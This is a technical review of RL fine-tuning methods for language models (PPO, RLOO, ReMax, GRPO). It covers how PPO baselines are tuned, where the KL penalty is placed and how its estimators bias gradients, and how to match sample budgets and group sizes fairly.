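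In the control runs, which had no such limit, dividing by the standard deviation made almost no difference in five of the six settings, but GRPO fell behind in Pendulum with 25 actions. There, some groups' standard deviations were hundreds of times larger than others', and the division gave starting states with almost nothing to learn as much weight as the most informative ones.

Under the gradient model, ReMax should have an alignment of 1, the same as RLOO, because its greedy baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. Its noise scale depends on how close the greedy response's reward is to the policy's average reward. The study did not measure this, so the batch size at which ReMax would catch up with PPO is unknown.

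## How PPO comparison arms are configured and tuned

Unlike critic-free methods, PPO requires choosing the critic's starting weights, learning rate and training targets, as well as the $\lambda$ that sets how much the policy relies on the critic. The table shows what four studies chose. Where a study lists a single $\lambda$, the table gives it for both the policy and the critic.

| Setting | Ahmadian and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | *VAPO*, ordinary PPO | Wei and colleagues, mathematics | Wei and colleagues, terminal tasks |
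|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy $\lambda$ | Not reported | 0.95 | 0.95 | Set by length, $\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.5 or 1.5 | Set by length, $\alpha$ = 0.5 or 1.5 |
| Critic $\lambda$ | Not reported | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Critic's starting weights | Not reported | Reward model | Reward model | Policy network with a scalar output | Policy network with a scalar output |
| Critic warm-up | Not reported | Not reported | None | 200 updates | 250 updates |
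| Policy learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Critic learning rate | Not reported separately | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Policy updates per sampled batch | 2 | 4 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Allowed probability ratio | Not reported | 0.8–1.2 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.5–5 | 0.5–5 |
| Responses per prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
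| Search over PPO's settings | Learning rate, two values | None | Not reported | Critic learning rate and passes, two values each | Critic learning rate and passes, two values each |

The *VAPO* column describes the ordinary PPO run that collapsed, not the finished method. Several other comparisons give less detail. For the ReMax experiments, Li and colleagues report neither PPO's $\lambda$ nor any search over PPO's settings, and the Logic-RL puzzle study lists settings only for REINFORCE++. DeepSeek ran PPO at two values of $\lambda$, and the VinePPO team searched over $\lambda$ along with other settings.

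### How the critic starts

A critic is usually a copy of a language model with a new last layer, the head, that outputs a single number. If the head's weights are random, its first predictions are too. Huang and colleagues initialized the head of their reward models with random weights that had a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs to the head. If those inputs have a typical size of 1, the output has a standard deviation of about 1. Pass-or-fail rewards have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so a critic initialized this way would start with errors at least twice as large as the variation it should predict.

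When the critic starts with a randomly initialised value head, its early errors only make the updates noisier at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, they dominate the advantages at the start of a long response, and until the critic improves, the policy moves towards text to which the random head happens to assign high values.

In their control tasks, Wei and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the head's weights to zero and adding a constant $b$, which was 0.63 in Pendulum. The critic then begins with the same prediction for every state, so all residuals except the last are zero. An action with $k$ more to come gets the advantage

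$$\hat A_t = \lambda^k (R - b).$$

Early actions receive a weak signal, but it has the correct sign.

Huang and colleagues initialized their critic from the reward model, citing earlier work in which this improved the policy's first gradients and reduced its drift. In one summary they show, the reward model's output rises from −4.87 at the first token to 0.65 at the last. This kind of upward slope later caused problems in long reasoning runs.

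Huang and colleagues also whiten the advantages, which means subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the average removes an error that is the same for every token, but not one that changes with position, so the upward slope in the predictions remains.

Warming up the critic, also called critic pretraining, addresses the slope directly. *VAPO* uses 50 warm-up steps and recommends continuing until measures such as the critic's loss and explained variance are satisfactory. Explained variance is a risky stopping rule by itself, since the critic in *VinePPO* scored well on it but failed to rank possible next steps.

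### Learning rates and the number of critic updates

A critic predicts the policy's success rate, which changes as the policy does, so the predictions of a slow critic are always out of date. Suppose the success rate rises by 0.2 percentage points per update and the critic removes a fraction $\kappa$ of its error each time. The error settles at $0.2/\kappa$ points, which is 10 points if $\kappa$ is 2% and 2 points if it is 10%.

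If the critic's predictions are all too low by the same amount $e$, a token followed by $k$ more tokens gets an extra advantage of $\lambda^k e$. When $\lambda$ is below 1, this favours ending the response early. An untrained critic can have the same effect.

*VAPO* sets the critic's learning rate to twice the policy's so that the critic can keep pace with the policy. Wei and colleagues used 2.5 times the policy's rate in mathematics and five times in the terminal tasks. Open-Reasoner-Zero also used five times. A faster critic isn't always necessary or sufficient. Huang and colleagues successfully used the same rate for the critic and the policy, and ordinary PPO collapsed in the *VAPO* experiments despite the doubled rate.

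The amount of critic training also varies widely. Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a crude measure of how far the critic's weights could move.

| Run | Critic updates | Learning rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues, Llama on HH | About 220 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.0002 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, Pythia on HH | 786 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.0008 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, Pythia on TL;DR | 1,200 | $10^{-6}$ | 0.0012 |
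| Wei and colleagues, terminal tasks | 250, then 200 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$, then $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.0015 |
| Wei and colleagues, mathematics | 200, then 800 | $2 \times 10^{-6}$, then $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.0024 |
| Huang and colleagues | About 7,800 | $3 \times 10^{-6}$, decreasing | 0.012 |

The first three rows assume that the critic used the one learning rate Ahmadian and colleagues report and made two updates per sampled batch. The Llama run went through about 112,000 prompts twice in batches of 2,048, or only 109 batches. By this measure, its critic could move only about a fiftieth as far as Huang and colleagues' critic. Wei and colleagues' critics could move further than that during pretraining alone.

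In the three runs by Ahmadian and colleagues, the gain from replacing PPO with vanilla policy gradient was smallest on TL;DR and largest on HH with Llama, so PPO trailed by the most where its critic had the least training. These runs can't establish the cause, because the dataset and model also changed, and the larger batches in the Llama run made each update more accurate. But an undertrained critic could plausibly explain the failed Llama run, and a longer warm-up would have tested this.

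Value clipping, an optional part of PPO, can slow the critic further. It stops training a prediction once the prediction has moved a set distance from its value at the start of the batch. Huang and colleagues set this distance to 0.2, so a prediction that starts at −4.87 and should be 0.65 takes roughly 28 batches to get there. That is a small part of their 1,953 batches, but it would be a quarter of the Llama run.

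Ahmadian and colleagues turned off value clipping for their clipping ablation, which implies that their other PPO runs used it, but they don't report the clipping limit. Wei and colleagues did not use value clipping.

### Defaults and hidden implementation details

Many PPO runs reuse existing settings. DeepSeek notes that most open-source implementations set $\lambda$ to 0.95 by default, and *VAPO* also calls this value standard practice. Huang and colleagues took their PPO settings from OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, changing only the learning rate.

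Schulman and colleagues developed GAE for simulated robots, which typically receive a reward at every step. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the estimate depends mainly on rewards within about 20 steps. A robot receives many real rewards in that window, but for most tokens of a long response there are none. Training on long responses with a $\lambda$ copied from a control task or a summarisation recipe therefore relies much more on the critic than the original task did.

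The effect of the usual clipping limit of 0.2 also depends on how many updates a run makes on each set of responses. Ordinary PPO in the *VAPO* experiments made 16, while Ahmadian and colleagues made two. A finding that clipping is unnecessary at two updates doesn't carry over to 16.

Choices that papers rarely list in their settings tables can also ruin a run. One example is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. It makes the policy assign a different probability to the same token each time it processes a response. The probability ratio then differs from 1 before any update, so clipping can remove gradients even though the policy hasn't changed. Huang and colleagues therefore disabled dropout.

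They also gave a score of −1 to any summary that lacked an end-of-text token, because their reward model learned to score only that token. Without this rule, the policy would train on meaningless scores for unfinished summaries. The first precaution also matters for critic-free methods that use a probability ratio, and the second for those that use such a reward model, so a comparison is only fair if every arm has both.

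### What counts as equal tuning

Giving each method the same number of trials sounds fair, but it favours methods with fewer settings. Suppose that one third of the plausible values for any setting work well, and that RLOO needs only a good learning rate while PPO also needs a good $\lambda$ and a good critic learning rate. A random trial then succeeds with probability 1/3 for RLOO and 1/27 for PPO. If $q$ is this probability, and a good configuration scores $h$ and a bad one $l$, the expected best score after $n$ trials is

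$$l + (h - l)\big(1 - (1-q)^n\big).$$

In an invented case, RLOO scores 45 with good settings and 35 with bad ones, while PPO scores 50 and 30.

| Trials | RLOO | PPO | PPO, with a good $\lambda$ already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.3 | 30.7 | 32.2 |
| 5 | 43.7 | 33.4 | 38.9 |
| 50 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 49.9 |

With five trials each, RLOO looks 10 points better, although PPO's best possible score is higher. The last column shows how much the result depends on the experimenter's knowledge. In practice, settings interact and experts don't choose them at random, so the gap would normally be smaller than in this example.

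Giving each method the same compute for tuning puts PPO at a disadvantage, because it gets fewer trials when each one also has to train a critic. Using the best known settings for each method avoids this disadvantage, but only if those settings come from a similar task. For example, PPO settings that worked well for short summaries ruined runs on long reasoning.

Tuning one method with more trials than another also biases the comparison. If identical runs differ by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of four runs will score about 2 points above the average even when the settings make no difference. Retraining the chosen configuration with new random seeds removes this advantage.

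What a search covers matters as well as how many values it tries. Ahmadian and colleagues tried learning rates of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ for PPO and chose the lower one. They tried nothing lower or in between, so they could not rule out a better rate, such as the $3 \times 10^{-6}$ that Huang and colleagues used. For RLOO they also tried $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which left the same gaps. Trying more learning rates would not have revealed a badly initialised critic.

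Supporters of critic-free methods can reply that ease of tuning is an advantage. Li and colleagues criticise PPO for "laborious hyper-parameter tuning", and Ahmadian and colleagues argue that tuning it well takes specialist expertise. For a team that can do only a few tuning runs, the rows for one and five trials matter more than the row for 50. A method that reliably gives good results with default settings may be the right choice for that team, even if another could beat it with more tuning.

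RLOO could be easier to tune than PPO without reaching higher final quality, so the two claims need different evidence. To show that RLOO is easier to tune, a study should report how each method's best score rises with the number of trials, including the failed ones. Showing that it reaches higher quality requires tuning both methods until further trials stop helping either. A single PPO run at default settings supports at most the claim about ease of tuning.

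How much tuning PPO needs also depends on whether someone has already tuned it for the same task. Huang and colleagues trained models of three sizes without searching over learning rates, but OpenAI had already run separate searches for each stage of the original project. Their success shows that good PPO settings can carry over to new models on the same task, but not that PPO needs little tuning on a new task. Critic-free methods also need tuning, as DeepSeek's clipping limit and Lian's tests of the KL weight showed.

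### GRPO arms in studies that favour critics

The same standards apply when a study proposes a critic and uses GRPO as the comparison arm. The tuning described in both the VC-PPO and VinePPO studies favoured PPO.

*VAPO* takes the scores for its critic-free competitors from published work, so only VAPO could have benefited from choices made during the new experiments. The paper's ablations used AIME 2024, the same 30 problems used to compare VAPO with DAPO. If the team also chose its settings by those scores, part of VAPO's lead could come from fitting those particular problems.

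In the 2026 batch-size study, Wei and colleagues searched only over critic settings, which GRPO doesn't have. Both methods used a policy learning rate taken from earlier work. This is more even-handed than a full search for PPO alone, but the study didn't tune that rate for either method. They checked GRPO's group size by measuring how closely its gradients matched a reference gradient, not by comparing finished training runs.

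In the terminal tasks, Wei and colleagues may have held GRPO back by leaving out of the update any group of attempts that all received the same reward. Tmax, the published recipe for training terminal agents that they mostly followed, replaces such groups by sampling new ones. At a batch size of 128, GRPO had only eight tasks with 16 attempts each, so losing two groups would remove a quarter of its data. Their choice is defensible because resampling would have given GRPO more attempts than PPO, but it means that PPO's lead at small batch sizes was measured against GRPO without resampling.

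An outside result suggests that this GRPO arm was nevertheless competently configured. The released Tmax model averaged 30.3% on the study's two terminal benchmarks. The study's GRPO agent scored 1.2 points lower than that at the smallest batch size and higher at the two larger ones. The training budgets may differ, but a badly configured GRPO would probably have scored well below the released model.

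Researchers can check a PPO arm by trying to reproduce published results before comparing it with other methods. Huang and colleagues published their code, trained models and training records for TL;DR summarization, including the failed runs. If a team's own PPO code can't match those results, its setup probably has a fault, which the team should fix before using PPO as a baseline for RLOO or GRPO.

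## Where the KL penalty is applied

PPO, RLOO and GRPO add the KL penalty at different points in their calculations, so the same weight $\beta$ can restrain one policy much more than another. An experiment that gives each algorithm its usual KL penalty therefore varies the effect of the penalty along with the rest of the algorithm.

### Four placements

Let $\kappa_t = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big)$ be the log-ratio at token $t$ and $K_i$ the sum of these over response $i$.

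PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty $\beta\kappa_t$ from the reward at every token, so the critic learns to predict future penalties as well as the final reward. At $\lambda = 1$, a token's advantage includes its own penalty and all later ones. At lower values of $\lambda$, distant penalties affect the advantage mainly through the critic's predictions.

RLOO subtracts $\beta K_i$ from the reward of the whole response before computing the baseline, which gives

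$$\hat A_i = \Big(R_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j\Big) - \beta\Big(K_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} K_j\Big).$$

The penalty lowers a response's advantage only if its $K_i$ is above the average for the other responses. This does not weaken the penalty on average, because subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged.

GRPO adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term. At the first update on a batch, the gradient of token $t$ gets the weight

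$$\frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R} - \beta\Big(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}\Big).$$

The second part bypasses the baseline, the standard deviation and the clipping.

The fourth option is to apply no penalty, as in DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero. This lets the policy explore more freely and saves the memory a reference model would use.

Suppose a response has two tokens with log-ratios of 0.2 and 0.6, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the only other response in the group has a total log-ratio of 0.2. The table shows what the penalty adds to each token's weight.

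| Placement | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, $\lambda = 1$, before subtracting the critic's forecast | −0.080 | −0.060 |
| RLOO | −0.060 | −0.060 |
| GRPO | −0.018 | −0.045 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 |

The first token's penalty is more than four times as large under PPO as under GRPO, because PPO also counts the second token's log-ratio. In a longer response, PPO counts the log-ratios of more later tokens. This is consistent with Li and colleagues having to cut $\beta$ tenfold when they used PPO's form of the penalty in ReMax.

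GRPO also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, because it divides only the reward by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma_R$. Relative to an undivided reward, the effective KL weight is therefore $\beta\sigma_R$. If one response in eight is correct, $\sigma_R$ is 0.33 and the penalty has about a third of the weight. If a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 3 within the group, the penalty has three times the weight.

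Moving the penalty into GRPO's reward creates a different problem if the code subtracts it before dividing. When every response to a prompt is correct, only the penalties differ, and the advantage becomes

$$\hat A_i = \frac{-\beta(K_i - \bar K)}{\beta\,\sigma_K} = -\frac{K_i - \bar K}{\sigma_K}.$$

If the KL penalty is part of the reward and every response in a GRPO group earns the same task reward, the responses' rewards differ only by the penalty. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then cancels the penalty coefficient $\beta$, so even a tiny penalty produces a full-sized update. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement-learning practice, recommends putting the penalty in the reward, but with GRPO that is safe only if the division is removed or applied to the task reward alone.

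When the KL penalty is part of PPO's reward, clipping a token removes the gradient from both the reward and the penalty. In GRPO, the penalty is a separate term in the loss, so its gradient still moves a clipped token's probability towards the reference model's.

### Why a correct KL estimate can give a wrong gradient

Code estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens. With $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, the three common estimators are

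$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u.$$

$k_1$ is the log-ratio $\kappa$ from above. Its average over the policy's own samples is the true KL divergence, although individual values can be negative. $k_3$ adds $u - 1$ to $k_1$. This term averages to zero, so $k_3$ is also unbiased. GRPO uses $k_3$ because it is never negative and is usually less noisy than $k_1$. $k_2$ is biased, but close to the true KL when the two models are similar.

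These properties concern the value of the KL divergence, while training uses its gradient. The policy's weights affect both the estimate for a given token and how often the policy samples that token, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

When an estimator is used as a loss, the software treats the sampled tokens as fixed, so differentiating it gives only the first part of the gradient. Adding the estimator to the reward instead gives only the second part.

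Suppose a policy can output only token A or token B. It outputs A 80% of the time, while the reference model outputs each token half the time. The policy has a single weight, the log-odds of A. The true KL divergence is 0.193, and its gradient with respect to that weight is 0.222. The gradient is positive because making A more likely would move the policy further from the reference model.

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average value | Gradient as a loss | Gradient in the reward |
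|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| $k_2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| $k_3$ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |

As a loss, $k_1$ has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy. $k_2$ gives the correct gradient even though its value is wrong. The gradient of $k_3$ as a loss has the right direction but a different size, because it follows the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta)$, which swaps the two models. In the reward, $k_3$ pushes this policy away from the reference model because it penalises B, which the policy already uses too little, six times as much as A. Using $k_3$ in both the loss and the reward gives the correct gradient, $0.300 - 0.078 = 0.222$.

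Swapping the two models in the KL penalty also changes the optimal policy. Tang and Munos (2025) derive both optimal policies in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. With the correct gradient, the optimal policy gives the zero-reward answer about once in 22,000 attempts. With $k_3$ as a loss, it does so about once in 21.

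Tang and Munos identify another error in per-token losses, which leave out an early token's effect on the KL of the tokens that follow. So even $k_2$, which gives the right gradient for a single choice, gives only part of the gradient for a whole response.

Reusing a batch adds more bias. When the penalty is in the reward, PPO's probability ratio corrects at each token for the fact that an older policy generated the batch. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that code with a separate KL loss commonly omits this correction. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that without it, $k_2$'s gradient also becomes biased, though generally less than those of $k_1$ and $k_3$.

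*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights correct this bias. Multiplying $k_1$ or $k_3$ by the probability ratio before differentiating gives the right gradient for each token's KL. The ratio equals 1 at the first update, but its gradient supplies the term that an ordinary loss omits.

PPO implementations differ too. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) describes code from the AlpacaFarm project that replaces negative KL estimates with zero to reduce noise. In the two-token example, this would shrink the gradient in the reward from 0.222 to 0.075.

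### Experiments that change only the penalty

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH problems and plotted training reward against KL. Using $k_1$ as a loss produced the most KL at a given reward. The curves for the correct per-token gradient and for $k_3$ as a loss were similar. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the direction of the divergence made little difference.

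They also trained an 8B model to imitate a 70B model by minimising KL alone. The two models started far apart. Using $k_3$ as a loss reduced the KL only a little, while the correct per-token gradient reduced it steadily. Counting each token's effect on later tokens reduced it faster. The results are reported only as curves, without final scores, and an imitation task exaggerates how much the estimator matters in training that also maximises a reward.

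Liu and colleagues (not the Dr. GRPO team) varied only the KL loss in GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 7,300 mathematics problems with eight responses per prompt, one update per batch and a $\beta$ of 0.5. With $k_1$ as a loss, training was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty, as the theory predicts. With $k_2$, the policy stayed closer to the reference model and rewards varied less than with $k_3$, but both losses led to lower rewards than training with no penalty.

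That experiment shows that $k_2$ restrains the policy more at the same $\beta$, but not that it gives a better reward for the same KL. The $\beta$ was more than 12 times DeepSeek's original 0.04, so the penalty had an unusually large influence.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative test for comparing the four algorithms. They kept RLOO's advantage fixed and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH, with five responses per prompt and four values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 1.

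| Estimator | In the reward | As a loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Stable, higher test scores | Unstable at some values of $\beta$ |
| $k_3$ | Partial or complete collapse at every $\beta$ | Stable, lower test scores |

They then compared the two stable versions on two mathematics tests and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. The table shows the average relative gain from using $k_1$ in the reward instead of $k_3$ as a loss. The Qwen figures are for $\beta = 0.05$.

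| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

These are percentages of the lower score, not percentage points, so a 6.2% gain on a score of 50 is 3.1 points. That is still as large as many of the published gaps between algorithms, even though the algorithm here was the same.

Part of the gain may come from a weaker effective penalty. Lower values of $\beta$ gave higher scores with both versions, so whichever version restrained the policy less at a given $\beta$ had an advantage. Shah and colleagues did not compare the two at equal KL. They found that $k_3$ as a loss kept $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta)$ lower, but $k_3$ as a loss reduces this particular divergence, so the result does not show which version restrained the policy more overall.

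Another of their tests better supports the gradient explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for 150 steps with $\beta$ at 0.1 and each estimator in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct. Both versions beat $k_3$ in the loss alone. The $k_3$ estimator had collapsed when used only in the reward, where part of its gradient is missing, but it did best on the science questions when used in both places.

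Whether a penalty helps depends on the training setup. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with RLOO to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, the run without a penalty did best. When they trained the same model on Countdown with Dr. GRPO, using responses from policies up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old, training without a penalty was unstable. Using either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ as a loss stabilised it.

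Neither RLOO nor Dr. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so these experiments do not test the case where $\beta$ cancels. The ranking of estimators also may not hold for other kinds of model. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which trains models that do not generate text strictly from left to right, $k_2$ was stable as a loss while $k_1$ and $k_3$ were not. The paper attributes $k_3$'s instability to its exponential term, which magnifies errors in the estimated log-probability of a response.

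### Fair controls for comparing the four methods

Several of the main comparisons change the KL penalty along with the algorithm.

| Comparison | KL penalty |
|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues | In the reward for PPO, REINFORCE and RLOO |
| Li and colleagues, ReMax study | In the reward for PPO and ReMax, but ReMax probably counted only each token's own penalty |
| DeepSeek, PPO and GRPO | In the reward for PPO, separate loss for GRPO |
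| Xie and colleagues | Separate loss for GRPO and REINFORCE++, not reported for PPO |
| Lian | Separate loss for GRPO, none for DAPO, not reported for PPO |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero and R1-Zero | None for PPO, separate loss for GRPO |
| Wei and colleagues, language models | None for PPO or GRPO |

The KL penalty cannot explain PPO's lead over GRPO at small batch sizes in the study by Wei and colleagues, because neither method used one. It also probably does not explain RLOO's lead over PPO in the study by Ahmadian and colleagues. In DeepSeek's comparison, it cannot explain why PPO did much worse at $\lambda = 0.95$ than at $\lambda = 1$, unless DeepSeek also changed the penalty between those two runs.

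Using the same $\beta$ for every algorithm is the weakest way to control for the KL penalty, because the same value can restrain the policy by different amounts under different algorithms. The best value also varies by task. In the Countdown study, GRPO did best at intermediate values.

Matching measured KL is better if every arm uses the same measure on the same prompts. An average of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.1 over 100 tokens and 1 over 1,000, so arms with the same KL per token can differ greatly in KL per response if their response lengths differ. Even a proper match compares the arms at only one level of KL, and their ranking could change at another.

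When staying close to the reference model matters, the fairest way to compare algorithms is to train each one at several values of $\beta$ and plot reward against total KL. One algorithm is better over a range of KL if it has higher reward at every KL in that range. The reward should come from a held-out judge or test, because a policy can exploit the reward model used in training, as two of Huang and colleagues' small PPO models did.

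For reasoning tasks with verifiable rewards, staying close to the reference model is often not a goal in itself. It is then simpler to compare accuracy on held-out problems, either with the penalty removed for every algorithm or with $\beta$ tuned separately for each, including zero as an option. Tuning is better when training reuses old responses, since some algorithms may need the penalty for stability more than others.

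No study found so far trains PPO, RLOO, ReMax and GRPO under each KL placement. Controlled experiments on RLOO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO show that the penalty can change a result by several points, but they test each method separately, so they don't show how much the penalty contributed to any published gap between the four methods.

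## Responses per prompt and equal sample budgets

Training runs that use the same number of prompts can generate and train on very different numbers of responses. Suppose PPO, RLOO and ReMax each use 256 prompts per policy update. PPO with one response per prompt generates 256 responses and trains on all of them. RLOO with four responses per prompt generates and trains on 1,024. ReMax generates 512 but trains on only 256, because it uses the greedy responses only as baselines. The last two rows of the table show what each algorithm gets from 102,400 generated responses.

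| | PPO, $G = 1$ | ReMax | RLOO, $G = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per update | 256 | 256 | 256 |
| Responses generated per update | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Responses trained on per update | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Updates in total | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Responses trained on in total | 102,400 | 51,200 | 102,400 |

RLOO trains on four times as much data as PPO when the two are given equal numbers of prompts or updates. ReMax trains on half as much data as PPO or RLOO when all three generate the same number of responses. Matching only the number of responses trained on leaves out the compute used to generate ReMax's greedy responses. GPU time includes all of this compute, as well as the compute used by PPO's critic, but it also depends on the hardware and the code.

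Comparing runs by their number of updates is especially unreliable. Open-Reasoner-Zero needed a tenth as many training steps as DeepSeek's run on the same base model, but this is weak evidence that it used less compute unless both runs used similar batch sizes.

### Two fair matches for PPO

To match RLOO's 1,024 responses per update, a researcher can keep the 256 prompts and have PPO sample four responses to each, or give PPO 1,024 different prompts with one response each. Repeating prompts trains both methods on the same prompts, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in results to the critic. Using more prompts takes advantage of PPO's ability to learn from a single response per prompt, but it goes through the dataset four times as fast, so 100,000 prompts would last 98 updates instead of 391.

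A simple noise model shows how much the choice should matter. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the true gradient from one prompt to another. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance among responses to the same prompt when the baseline is that prompt's exact mean reward. As in the ReMax calculation, assume that the size of a response's gradient is unrelated to its reward. For a batch of $B$ responses, the variance of the gradient is then approximately

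$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(G\tau^2 + \frac{G}{G-1}\sigma^2\Big) \;\text{for RLOO}, \qquad \frac{1}{B}\big(G\tau^2 + \sigma^2\big) \;\text{for PPO},$$

if PPO uses $\lambda = 1$ and its critic predicts each prompt's mean reward exactly. The first term grows with $G$ because larger groups leave room for fewer prompts. The factor $G/(G-1)$ is the cost of estimating the baseline from a few responses. The table gives the variance in units of $\sigma^2/B$.

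| Method | $\tau^2 = \sigma^2/10$ | $\tau^2 = \sigma^2/100$ |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, $G = 1$ | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| PPO, $G = 4$ | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| RLOO, $G = 2$ | 2.20 | 2.02 |
| RLOO, $G = 4$ | 1.73 | 1.37 |
| RLOO, $G = 8$ | 1.94 | 1.22 |
| RLOO, $G = 16$ | 2.67 | 1.23 |
| RLOO, $G = 64$ | 7.42 | 1.66 |

RLOO's noise is lowest near $G = 1 + \sigma/\tau$, which is about 4 in the first column and 11 in the second. Bansal and colleagues found that noise among responses to the same prompt dominates in GRPO training. Their result is closer to the second column, where the two ways of matching PPO differ by only 3%.

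VAPO scored 5 points lower with one response per prompt than with 16, so PPO may not perform best when given more distinct prompts with only one response each. A careful comparison would report PPO results with both one and several responses per prompt.

### What happens when total responses match

In their 2026 batch-size study, Li and colleagues tested whether the total number of responses is the right measure of a GRPO batch. They compared GRPO runs using 128 prompts per update and eight responses per prompt with runs using 64 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, then repeated the comparison with twice as many prompts. Within each pair, accuracy followed a similar curve when plotted against the total number of responses trained on.

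The noise model predicts this, since going from 8 to 16 responses reduces the $G/(G-1)$ factor by only 7%. Li and colleagues tested only these two group sizes, so their result does not show that groups of 2 or 64 would also be interchangeable.

They also varied the number of prompts from 64 to 4,096 at $G = 8$, scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The curves stayed aligned from 64 to 1,024 prompts. With 2,048 or 4,096 prompts, the model needed 60% more responses to reach 77% accuracy on AIME problems.

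Doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without changing the learning rate also wasted responses. The model needed 204,800 responses to reach the target instead of 122,880, an increase of 67%. Because Li and colleagues evaluated the model only at intervals, the true increase could be nearer 50%. When they adjusted the learning rate, they counted no increase, although the checkpoint they used scored 76.7%, just short of the target.

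PPO's curves, from a different model and dataset, stayed aligned between 256 and 2,048 responses per update. For a fair match, raising PPO from 256 to 1,024 responses should therefore come with twice the learning rate, following the square-root rule. Otherwise, PPO may waste some of the extra data. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, also found that at a batch size of 8,192 the square-root rule worked better than keeping the learning rate fixed or scaling it in proportion to batch size.

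The PPO curves leave out the roughly 31,000 responses (30 batches of 1,024) used to warm up the critic. The omission does not matter when comparing how the policy learns across PPO runs, but a comparison with GRPO should include these responses.

Bansal and colleagues add that the largest efficient batch is much larger when training reuses old responses. Algorithms that reuse data to different degrees may therefore suit different batch sizes.

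### Experiments that change the group size

Cheng and colleagues studied how to split a fixed budget of generated responses between the number of prompts per update, the number of responses per prompt (the group size) and the number of updates. They ran about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments, mainly with GRPO, on three models with up to 8 billion parameters. The best group size rose with the budget and then levelled off. With 32 prompts per update, it reached 512 on easy mathematics problems but stayed lower on hard ones, where groups of 512 reduced final performance.

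These runs partly confound group size with batch size. At 32 prompts per update, raising $G$ from 8 to 512 also raises the batch from 256 responses to 16,384. In a cleaner test on easy problems, Cheng and colleagues fixed the batch at 8,192 responses. More prompts per update worked best when there were few updates, and larger groups worked best when there were many. They found no such steady trend on hard problems.

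The noise model can't explain why groups of hundreds of responses would help at a fixed batch size. Cheng and colleagues attribute the benefit to interference, in which learning one problem undoes progress on another. They found that larger groups spread improvement more evenly across problems.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation could also contribute. At $G = 512$, it can make the weight of a group with one correct response, relative to an evenly split group, up to 11 times what it would be under RLOO. The division is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues report the same general trend with PPO.

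Cheng and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who compared only groups of 8 and 16 and counted only responses that passed a filter. Cheng and colleagues counted every generated response and tested a far wider range of group sizes.

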